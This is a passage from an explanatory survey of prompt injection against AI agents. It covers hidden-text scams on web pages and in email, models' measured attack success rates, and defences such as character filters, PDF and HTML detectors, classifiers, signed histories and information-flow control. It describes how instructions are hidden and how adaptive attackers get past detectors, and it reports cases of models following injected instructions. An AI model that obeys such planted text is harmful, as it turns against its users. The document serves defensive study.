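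The second scam imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present the fake site to models as the official one. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page. An agent is less likely to be fooled if it can compare a page with a trusted source.

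A cryptocurrency wallet linked to the first scam had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested. Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. The page also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not have proved that an agent made it. The running-shoe site in Unit 42's report is also on Zscaler's list of sites connected with this scam, so the two reports partly describe the same activity.

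Both scammers filled their pages with search terms to make agents more likely to find them. An average over the whole web, such as one page in 124,000, is therefore a poor guide to the risk of any particular search. Someone searching for an obscure programming error, for example, may find a page written for that search.

### Hidden instructions in email

Evidence about email is thinner because only the mail providers can crawl private messages. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes more than a million retail-themed phishing messages with hidden text. The text was meant to confuse spam filters, like the tag characters Microsoft found earlier that year, and contained no instructions for an assistant.

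In October 2026 Barracuda, which sells email security, reported phishing messages that addressed AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one that looked like internal correspondence from a public-sector organisation. It carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and a hidden instruction meant to make the recipient's AI assistant summarise the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how many such messages it had seen or whether any assistant had complied.

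Steve Wilson, quoted by ReversingLabs, sees signs that attackers are experimenting and that underground communities are trading tools for these attacks, but he has not seen evidence that the technique has become routine in email. This seems the fairest reading for now. Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Barracuda sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but they also see traffic that independent researchers can't.

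### Current models in their developers' own tests

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. The prompt injection tests they report there use attacks designed to succeed, so these are harder to resist than most of what Khodayari and colleagues found on the web.

Results for a single model can vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

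If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, more than 99% of attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The lower figure suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was vulnerable to others, and that an attacker therefore gains more from finding the right attack than from repeating one.

Models' resistance to prompt injection improved quickly during 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. In July, it released Claude Opus 5 and described prompt injection as the area of agent safety with the largest gains over Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any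 of 129 scenarios.

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but it doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, a true rate of about 2% could still produce no successes. Real attackers can also study a released model and look for attacks the test left out.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when the attacker typed into the chat and higher ones when the attack came through tools or outside content, as hidden text on a web page does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies to tests of prompt injection.

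These figures also come from the developers' strongest models. An application that summarises thousands of pages may use a smaller model to save money, and it is likely to send that model plain text for the same reason. In Khodayari and colleagues' experiment, smaller models given plain text were the most likely to follow hidden instructions.

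## Removing and detecting hidden content before the model reads it

An application can inspect a page, file or message before the model reads it, then clean it, block it or warn the user. The simplest filters look for invisible characters. Others examine a page's markup, compare the extracted text with the displayed view, or look for wording that seems to instruct a model.

### Filtering invisible characters

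The AWS guide *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* recommends removing every tag character before text reaches the model. Java stores each tag character in two parts, and a single removal pass can leave stray parts that combine into a new tag character. AWS advises Java developers to repeat the removal until the text stops changing and to delete any stray parts. It considers such filtering fundamental for critical applications, but Google declined in 2025 to remove tag characters from the calendar entries that Gemini reads.

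Removing tag characters does little harm to legitimate text. It turns the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags, which AWS thinks will not affect most businesses. A filter can avoid this by leaving those three sequences alone, as Microsoft did in its phishing rule.

Developers who want to detect suspicious text without changing it can count the tags. Cisco published a rule that matches only text with more than ten tags, because real hidden instructions are likely to be longer than that. Each of the three flag emoji uses six tags, so a message with one flag passes, but two trigger a false positive. AWS also offers a filter that blocks prompts or replies containing tags but cannot remove the tags, and advises customers to test it on their normal traffic first.

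Zero-width characters are harder to filter because ordinary writing needs them. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, includes a function that deletes the zero-width joiner and non-joiner from outside text. This would damage Indic text and split a family emoji into separate people. A filter could instead keep these characters where a script or emoji uses them and delete them elsewhere, but its rules would be more complicated. None of the five steps in *enclawed*'s function removes tag characters, so a developer who relied on it alone would still be vulnerable to the trick Goodside demonstrated in 2024.

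### Filtering a page's markup

A markup filter is meant to remove text that a browser would not show. It can search the HTML for common hiding methods, or load the page in a browser and check each element's size, colour and position, as Khodayari and colleagues did for their survey.

In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested a markup filter and a character filter separately. They planted instructions in 6,200 pages resembling social media posts, then had a system retrieve the most relevant passages for each question and pass them to one of four open-weight models. The table gives the attack success rate for each hiding place.

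| Where the instruction was | No defence | Markup filter | Character filter | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

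Each filter had almost no effect on what the other targets, so an application needs both. The setup in the last column also required every sentence of the reply to cite a retrieved passage, so its low rates are not due to the filters alone. The models are small or old by current standards, and the differences between columns are more informative than the rates themselves.

The markup filter added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and the character filter added 5. Together, the two filters reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

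That average may hide larger losses for some users. The markup filter was effective against attacks in image descriptions because it removed or neutralised the descriptions, but a model that does not receive the images then has no other way to determine what they show. A blind user who asks an assistant about a chart could get a worse answer than their own screen reader would have given. Dropping every undisplayed element would also remove the collapsed answers on a help page. PixieBrix's filter keeps undisplayed and off-screen text for reasons like these, so attackers can still use two of the most useful ways to hide instructions.

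### Comparing the extracted text with the displayed page

A filter that lists hiding methods will miss a method nobody has added to the list. Murray designed PhantomLint, a free tool for PDFs and web pages, to detect hidden text however someone has hidden it. PhantomLint checks whether the words stored in a document also appear on the displayed page:

1. It divides the document into blocks of text.
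2. It compares each block with ten phrases typical of injected instructions, such as "give a positive review". A small language model measures similarity of meaning, so the wording need not match exactly. PhantomLint skips any block that resembles none of them.
3. For each suspicious block, it finds the smallest area of the page that contains the block and makes an image of that area.
4. It runs OCR on the image.
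5. It lists the words that are in the stored text but missing from the OCR result. These count as hidden.
6. It reports any passage that is both suspicious and hidden.

White text, covered text and text in an altered font all fail the comparison in the same way. If a block lies outside the page, its image is empty, so all its words count as hidden. For PDFs, PhantomLint first switches on every layer and enlarges the page area, because otherwise its extraction software could miss text on switched-off layers or outside the page. The method should also not flag the invisible text layer of a scanned document, because the same words are visible in the scan.

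Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents. He made 26 of them to cover the known hiding methods, and PhantomLint found the hidden text in all 26. Another 119 were real documents, mostly CVs and research papers, of which 113 contained a hidden instruction and six contained only visible ones. PhantomLint found at least part of the hidden instruction in all 113 and did not flag the other six. The remaining 3,257 were the papers accepted by ICML in 2025. PhantomLint flagged three of these, all wrongly, for a false-positive rate of 0.092%.

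These results are very good, but the test favoured PhantomLint. Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for stock phrases, some of which are also on PhantomLint's list. The test therefore shows that PhantomLint can detect whether an instruction similar to those on its list is hidden, but it doesn't measure how often the tool would recognise other instructions. PhantomLint would probably miss the extra problem in Howard's algebra quiz, which resembles none of the ten phrases.

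The ICML result is also ambiguous. Murray chose these papers because the organisers had reported hidden instructions in some of them, but PhantomLint found none. The instructions may have been removed from the final versions, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

On a 2021 laptop, PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper and 44 seconds per document in the real-world set. Checking all the accepted ICML papers at that speed takes about 62 hours. This is fast enough for a conference, where reviewing lasts for weeks, but too slow for an assistant that has to answer a question about a web page within seconds.

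### 29,322 PDFs with a known answer

Researchers can't be sure that a real document they count as harmless contains nothing hidden. Thienpreecha and Subramanian avoided this problem in *CrackedPDFs* by generating all their files. They started with 4,983 one-page documents, such as memos, invoices and course outlines, and produced 29,322 PDFs, of which 9,774 contained hidden instructions.

If the program that inserts the instructions also changes something else in the file, a detector may score well on generated files by learning to recognise that other change. The researchers therefore made matched controls, which are harmless variants of the same base documents as the injected files. They also kept all versions of a document in the same data split, so that no detector was tested on a version of a document it had trained on.

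Their main detector is a hybrid that uses two kinds of evidence. One is the structure of the PDF, including text outside the page, invisible text and very small fonts. The other is the extracted text, from which the researchers had removed known traces of the generating program. On 2,919 test files, it produced these results:

| | Detector flagged the file | Detector passed the file |
|---|---|---|
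| File contained an injection | 971 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) |
| File was harmless | 78 (false positives) | 1,868 (true negatives) |

*Precision* is the share of flagged files that really contain an injection. The detector flagged 971 files correctly and 78 wrongly, so its precision was 971 ÷ 1,049, or 92.6%. *Recall* is the share of injected files that the detector flags, here 971 ÷ 973, or 99.8%. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.960. A detector that flagged every file would have perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 would be low.

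Precision depends on how common injections are, and a third of these test files contained one. If a company received 100,000 PDFs and 100 of them contained hidden instructions, a detector with the same error rates would flag nearly all 100, but also about 4,000 harmless files. Only about one alert in 41 would be real.

The company could see many more or many fewer false positives than this, because the benchmark's false positives were not spread evenly across the harmless files. On the 973 injected files and their 973 matched controls, the detector was right 95.9% of the time, so it made about 80 mistakes. Only two of these can be missed injections, so at least 77 of the 78 false positives must have been matched controls, and the detector made almost no mistakes on the other harmless files. The number of false positives in an office therefore depends on how many ordinary documents resemble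 the matched controls, which a benchmark of generated files can't establish.

The injected file scored higher than its control in all 973 pairs, which shows that the detector picked up a real difference. But a company would not have a matched control for each incoming file. It would have to choose a fixed score above which to treat files as suspicious, so the 95.9% is the more practical figure.

### A perfect score that did not count

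One of the comparison models achieved a perfect score on the test files. It used only the extracted text and gave extra weight to words that distinguish one document from another. The researchers found that it relied on markers and artificial phrases from the program that had inserted the instructions. The program put the same marker around every hidden message so that the researchers could confirm the insertion had worked. They discounted the score because the model had learned to recognise the benchmark, and no real attacker would add those markers.

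The hybrid detector was not given the markers, but its training and test messages came from the same program. To test how well it generalized, the researchers withheld some hiding methods from training. It performed well on several of them but failed on acrostics, in which certain letters of a visible text spell out a message. It ranked the injected file above its control in only 42.4% of acrostic pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. An acrostic contains no white text or tiny font for a detector to find. The benchmark measures only detection, so it does not show whether a model would notice or follow such a message.

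### What flattening removes

Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue that an application should check a PDF for hidden content before converting it to plain text, because the conversion removes the evidence that content was hidden.

They also tested PromptGuard, Meta's small classifier for prompt injection, on the extracted text. It detected only 25.2% of the injected files, with an F1 of 0.390. This supports their argument less than it appears to, because the hybrid was trained on these documents and PromptGuard was not, so the missing structure doesn't explain the whole gap between them.

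Structural evidence was not enough by itself either. Two models limited to it reached F1 scores of 0.502 and 0.651, and a set of fixed rules reached 0.623. Harmless files also contain small print and invisible text layers, so a detector needs to assess the content of hidden text as well as its presence.

Murray makes the better case for the flattening argument by pointing out that a check that receives only text cannot tell hidden instructions from visible ones. An application can avoid this problem by checking the original file before flattening it, and could also pass the result of the check along with the text. In Khodayari and colleagues' experiment, models followed hidden instructions most often when they received plain text, so keeping some structure may help the model as well as the check.

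Working from an image of the page avoids flattening but depends on accurate OCR. All three of PhantomLint's false positives came from OCR failures, two on letters from outside the English alphabet and one on very small type. The right OCR setting for low-contrast text depends on whether the goal is to recover what the user can see or what the model might read. PhantomLint is built for the first goal, so it blurs faint areas to keep OCR from reading letters a person would miss. *SnapGuard* (2026), a detector for agents that browse by screenshot, is built for the second and reverses the brightness of parts of the image so that OCR can read them.

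### Classifiers that look for instructions

A content classifier looks for text intended to redirect the model, wherever it appears, whereas the filters above look for hidden text. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier designed for AI browsers such as Comet. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes Comet.

Whenever a tool brings in outside content, the system scans the original rather than a model's summary of it, because the summary may omit the injection or already be influenced by it. The system splits long pages into pieces and blocks the whole page if any piece looks malicious. It then sends the agent a short notice explaining why the page is missing, so that the agent does not try again.

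On a test set of 3,680 generated pages, the classifier had a precision of 97.8%, a recall of 84.1% and an F1 of 0.904, missing about one injection in six. It usually took less than a second. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, took far longer at its most accurate setting and reached an F1 of 0.863. The classifier did slightly better on websites it had not trained on, but its F1 fell to 0.788 when the injections were in kinds of places absent from its training data.

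PromptGuard-2, a newer version of Meta's classifier, detected 21 to 22% of the injections even though it received the full HTML. This makes it more likely that PromptGuard's poor result on PDFs came largely from the classifier, not flattening.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how well more than 20 models detected injections in different parts of a page. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of injections caught and the share of harmless pages passed, was 87 to 92% for injections in comments, hidden text and other places a browser does not show, but 69 to 75% for most of those in visible text. Hiding an instruction from people may therefore make it easier for software to find. But the researchers inserted the hidden instructions directly and used a language model to blend the visible ones into the surrounding page, so the wording may explain much of the difference.

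Legitimate hidden content also reduced the models' accuracy. Web pages contain comments, text for screen readers and invisible form fields that carry security codes. When the researchers added three such elements to a page, average accuracy fell from about 90% to about 81%.

### False positives in current models

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) extended this work with 38,675 pairs of pages that were identical except that one page in each pair contained an injection. Most of the injections came from live websites that Perplexity's browser agent had read over the previous year. The researchers supplied every page as HTML, Markdown, a structured description and a screenshot. They kept only injections that appeared in all four versions, including the screenshot, so the results mainly concern visible text.

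| Detector | F1 on HTML | Harmless HTML pages flagged | F1 on Markdown | Harmless Markdown pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (trained on this data) | 0.983 | 1.4% | 0.933 | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916 | 14.3% | 0.913 | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.893 | 21.0% | 0.890 | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.865 | 4.0% | 0.849 | 3.8% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general-purpose models but flagged about one in seven harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer harmless pages but missed more injections. BrowseSafe-Guard, a very small model, had a higher F1 than both, though it had the advantage of training on similar pages. Its false-positive rate was five times as high on Markdown as on HTML. Markdown drops much of a page's markup, so losing structure may hurt detection even when the injection is visible.

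The format also affected which injections a model caught. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b found 73.7% of them in its best format, but 87.7% when a warning in any of the three text formats counted as a detection. Checking several formats would also add false positives. Screenshots hurt some models' performance much more than others'. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did almost as well on screenshots as on text, while GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 0.784 to 0.375.

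Models often followed injections that they could recognise. Each of 15 models did an ordinary task on each injected page and, in a separate detection test, only looked for injections. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it flagged the same injection in the detection test. Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 15.8% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%. A separate check for injections before the task begins may therefore help an application, even if the same model does both jobs.

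An attacker who can keep trying can get past such a check. The researchers let an automated attacker revise its text after each failure, with up to 64 attempts per task. Against an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the original injections, which were already on the web, succeeded in 4.0% of tasks, or 1.4% with BrowseSafe-Guard in front of the agent. With revision, the rates rose to 93.6% without the detector and 84.2% with it. The detector also blocked some harmless pages, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 98% to 91%.

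### Google's layers around Gemini

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that check emails and files when a user asks Gemini about them. If only some of the material looks malicious, Gemini answers from the rest. Other defenses remind the model to stick to the user's task, block external images, remove suspicious links from replies, and ask the user to confirm risky actions such as deleting calendar events.

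One layer can stop an attack that another misses. If the classifier misses a hidden instruction to leak data through an image address, the application still won't load the image. But blocking images doesn't stop the model from making a false statement, which needs neither an image nor a link. A month after Google's announcement, Figueroa published the email that made Gemini generate a false password warning with a phone number. Google was still introducing the classifiers at the time, so this is not a fair test of the finished system.

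In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (April 2026), Gavish explains how Google updates these defences. Its staff collect new attacks from their own tests, outside researchers and public reports, generate variants of each, and retrain the classifiers on them. Because retraining takes time, they can first block an urgent threat with a simple rule. Gavish writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". He reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no figures, so outsiders can't compare Google's classifiers with BrowseSafe or PromptGuard.

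### Warning the user

When a filter silently removes hidden text, the user doesn't learn that someone tried to manipulate the assistant. Google shows a notice instead. In its example, a user asks Gemini to summarize a file, and Gemini withholds the summary and displays a yellow banner with a link to a help page. The user can then be more careful with the sender's other files.

A general warning doesn't let the user judge whether the filter was right. Showing the suspicious text would help, since a teacher could see that a flagged passage was a note to students. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep the malicious text out of the notice their agent receives. The agent might follow the instruction while trying to explain it, and the explanation could help an attacker improve the next attempt. Ordinary software could show the passage to the user without sending it through the model, which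 would prevent the agent from following the instruction but could still help the attacker.

An interface can display a symbol wherever an invisible character occurs. *enclawed* replaces some control characters with a visible mark, but not zero-width characters. Marking every zero-width character would clutter ordinary Hindi text and emojis with symbols. Tag characters are better candidates for marking, except in the three flag emojis that use them, because hardly any other legitimate text contains them.

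Murray argues that people will stop using a detector that raises many false alarms. At GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate in *BrowseSafe++*, someone whose assistant read 50 harmless pages a day would get about ten false warnings and would probably learn to dismiss them.

### Visible injections pass most of these filters

Removing tag characters, dropping undisplayed elements and comparing the text with the displayed page all leave visible text alone, as they should, so an instruction written visibly in a product review gets past all three. In Guo and Wei's experiment, commands in visible text made up 49% of the attacks that still succeeded after the defences were applied.

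Only the content classifiers examine visible text, and they miss some attacks and flag some harmless text. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate any class of them, and that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or a bank account. This is a reason to limit what such an agent can do, while keeping filters that stop most known attacks with little overhead.

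Some harmful text contains no instruction for a classifier to find. The late comment in CodeAnt's test of Claude Code Action was visible and supplied a false value for a release approval. Its wording would not have seemed odd to a person reading it. The comment was untrustworthy because of who had written it and when, and neither fact was in the text.

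## Tracking where each piece of text came from

The words of an instruction often don't show whether an application should obey it. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) imagine an agent that is reading a company's documents and finds a request to verify the system by locating its login credentials. The same wording could come from the company's own software as a routine step or from an attacker who planted it in a document.

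An application that records provenance can treat the two cases differently. It tracks who supplied each piece of text, through which channel, and whether the text has changed since, and limits what the text may influence. In CodeAnt's test of Claude Code Action, a rule that only maintainers may supply release approvals would have kept out the false value, however ordinary it looked. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that harm can come from what a text influences as well as from what it contains.

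### Marking outside text and ranking roles

The simplest approach is to show the model which text came from outside. *Spotlighting*, which Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, marks or encodes that text so that its origin stands out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) also describes sandwich prompting, which repeats the user's task after the outside text. Developers can use either method with any model, because both change only the prompt.

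Other methods change the model. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the input and trains the model to follow only the instructions. The *instruction hierarchy*, which Wallace and colleagues described in 2024, trains a model to rank message roles. Kaya and colleagues note that commercial models have since adopted it.

In early results, StruQ cut the success rate of one common, fixed style of attack from 96% to zero, according to *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026). But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defences. Those attacks got past a combination of StruQ and the instruction hierarchy 100% of the time, and past 12 similar defences with comparable ease.

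Outside text can also imitate role labels. Giovanny and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Chang and colleagues, in which fake labels in tool output raised the attack success rate from about 5% to 32%. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models respond more to a passage's style than to its label.

Role labels still help. In Kaya and colleagues' test chatbot, attacks through customer reviews succeeded much less often when the reviews had the tool role instead of the system role. Some attacks still succeeded, which may be tolerable for a shop's chatbot but not for an agent that can make payments.

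### Checking that nobody has changed the history

Role labels offer no protection if someone can rewrite the conversation history, as visitors could with eight of the website plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied. An application can detect such changes without relying on the model. Each time it saves a message, it computes a *hash*, a short code that depends on the whole text. Before it sends the history to the model, it computes the hash again and compares it with the original.

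A toy version of this method numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26. To get each message's code, it adds the values of the message's letters to three times the previous message's code and keeps the last two digits. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot "Refund?", the chatbot replies "No", and the customer asks "Why?" Someone then changes the stored reply to "Yes".

| Turn | Original message | Original code | Message after the change | Recomputed code |
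|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, customer | Refund? | 68 | Refund? | 68 |
| 2, chatbot | No | 33 | Yes | 53 |
| 3, customer | Why? | 55 | Why? | 15 |

The letters of "Refund" add up to 68, which is the first code. "No" adds up to 29, and 29 + 3 × 68 = 233, so the second code is 33. Changing "No" to "Yes", which adds up to 49, gives 49 + 3 × 68 = 253, so the second code becomes 53. Each code includes the one before it, so the third code also changes, even though the third message is the same. The shop saved 55 as the code for the whole conversation and now gets 15. The check fails, and the application can restore a clean copy or stop.

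This toy code is easy to fool because "On" and "No" have the same letters and so get the same code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which cryptographers designed so that nobody could feasibly find two texts with the same code.

Even a good hash can't reveal tampering if the attacker can replace the saved hash along with the message. Giovanny and colleagues tested their own check against 20 such attacks, and it caught none. The application has to keep the hash where the attacker can't write, or sign it with a secret key so that nobody else can produce a valid replacement. *ElephantAgent* (2026) describes an agent that uses trusted hardware to hold a ledger that programs can add to but not edit. The agent starts planning only once its current state matches the ledger.

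An attacker might also reuse an old but genuine request. Rajagopalan and Rao prevent this by numbering each state of the conversation and rejecting any request whose number is out of date.

Honest users change their histories too. *VCT* (2026), which proposes signed transcripts for chat services, notes that they regenerate replies, delete conversations and use several devices at once. Regenerating a reply creates a second branch of the conversation, which a simple chain of codes can't represent. VCT therefore signs the state of the user's whole account, including branches and deletions. The user's devices also compare their signed records, which would expose a server that showed them different histories.

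Rajagopalan and Rao extend signatures from messages to permissions. Every instruction that an agent derives from the user's request carries a signed link back to that request, and each step can remove permissions but not add them. If the user allows access to sales figures and forbids access to passwords, no later step can open the passwords, whatever the model writes. They report that the system caught every attack in a representative set, with no false positives. They built the system on the platform of MACAW Security, where Rajagopalan works. The guarantee covers only what the agent may access, so an injected instruction to misreport the sales figures could stay within the permissions.

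### Eight families of defences in one test

Developers usually test each defence on their own set of attacks, which makes the results hard to compare. Giovanny and colleagues ran the same tests on eight families of defences, using 3,249 sessions and models from three companies. A standard session had 15 turns. The first four were ordinary conversation, the fifth contained the attack, and the rest were used to check whether the model adopted a false claim.

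Three of the eight families protect the stored history with hashes, signatures or a ledger. Four are older prompt injection defences, including delimiters and sandwich prompting. The eighth is a group of three "gates" for outside text that contains orders to accept a claim. One gate refuses anything that matches a pattern. Another separates instructions from data, as StruQ does. The last refuses only when text from a content source is written as if it had the authority of an instruction.

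| Defence | Altered history caught | Direct orders caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures or a ledger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Four older defences | 10% | 100% | 35–50% |
| Gate that matches patterns | Not tested | 100% | 40% of neutral sessions, 100% of those with instruction-like wording |
| Gate that separates instructions from data | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the source | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

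In a separate test, the hash check detected all 126 changes to the stored history in each of two models, with no false positives in 600 other sessions. Any working hash check should do this, so the result mainly confirms that the researchers built this one correctly. The check slowed the typical reply by 12 to 14%, missing their target of less than 5%.

The strongest guarantee covered altered histories, the attack that had the least effect in these tests. Without any defence, the two models with reported figures adopted the false claim in only 0.1 to 5.6% of replies after someone altered the history. Direct orders worked 94% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 84% on GLM-4.5-Air. Forged histories were much more effective in Kaya and colleagues' tests, which tried to make a chatbot break its owner's rules.

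Pattern-based defences flagged harmless sessions because ordinary conversations contain the same phrases as attacks. The word "peer-reviewed", for example, could trigger them. The gates that separated instructions from data or checked the source did far better, holding adoption to 1.2% or less without flagging any harmless sessions. However, each gate was tested on only 40 harmless sessions, so its true false-positive rate could still be several percent.

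These two gates also depended on wording more than their design suggests, because they acted only on text that visibly claimed authority. When the researchers reworded the orders so that they no longer looked like orders, but kept them in the same untrusted source, Gemini adopted the false claim in 48.6% of replies without a defence, 49.5% with one gate and 47.7% with the other.

None of the study's checks flagged any of the 120 sessions in which researchers spread a false claim over several fragments. Each fragment had a valid record and contained nothing suspicious. Models adopted the false claim at rates from zero to 34%, depending on the model and how the researchers had divided the claim. To catch such claims, an application would have to examine what the fragments imply together, which provenance records don't show.

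### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, uses ordinary software rather than the model to decide whether an agent may take a dangerous action. The software labels each piece of data, copies the labels to anything derived from that data, and checks them before the agent acts.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) attaches two labels to data. The first records whether the data is trusted, and anything made from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The second lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one email and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

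Two rules then cover most cases. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision. It may send information only to people allowed to read it.

If the planning model reads even one untrusted email, however, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. Most systems avoid this with an idea that Willison published in 2023, which is to use two models and let only one of them read untrusted text. CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, is the best-known version. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague:

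1. The planning model reads the user's request, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the notes in a variable that the planning model doesn't see.
3. A second, quarantined model summarises the notes. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and its permitted readers.
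5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the developer's rules.

An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add another email to a program that the planning model has already written.

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, plans one step at a time. It too hides untrusted data in variables, but the planning model can open a variable, after which its later actions count as untrusted. The planning model can also send the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no is too short to carry an injected instruction, so a developer can allow the agent to act on it, though the answer may still be wrong.

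FIDES does not prevent every leak. An observer may learn private information from the agent's choice of actions, even if no private text leaves the system. For example, if an agent books a specialist only when a private test result is positive, the booking reveals the result. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block too many ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that the guarantee is weakest in systems where data and instructions are interchangeable, because an attacker can then leak information efficiently through the agent's choices.

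### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Without label checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either.

The figure of zero excludes cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had scored wrongly, including attacks that changed some text without changing the agent's actions. The researchers also marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The test therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a developer has to choose labels without knowing which fields attackers will use.

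The checks also stopped the agents from completing many legitimate tasks. The table gives completion rates with no attack present.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks failed because the rules blocked them by design. A user may ask an agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the rules forbid the payment because the file is untrusted. A better model would not change that. Other failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables, which were rarer with a better model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

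Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think such comparisons make label checks look worse than they are. In real use, a cautious agent without labels asks its user to approve every consequential action, but in the benchmark it can act freely. So they counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish with no approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES finished 50.1%.

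The paper's own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but also tells the planning model about the labels and rules, so the model can look for a plan that complies. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES over the whole benchmark (19.2 instead of 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% instead of 75.7%).

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If a friendly email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent can then do all ten. But if the approval screen shows the email as a mail program would, an instruction hidden in white text becomes trusted along with the visible list. The screen should show the exact text that the model will receive. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such screens to future work, and their security results assume that the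 user rejects any action that comes from an injection.

### FIDES as a product feature

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts GitHub issues. A stranger posts a bug report containing an instruction to publish a file of secrets as a comment. Even if the model follows the instruction and opens the file, the software labels the contents as private. Comments on the project are public, so the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

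By default, the feature also hides untrusted text from the main model and passes it to a quarantined one. This requires running a second model, and the agent works from summaries instead of the original text.

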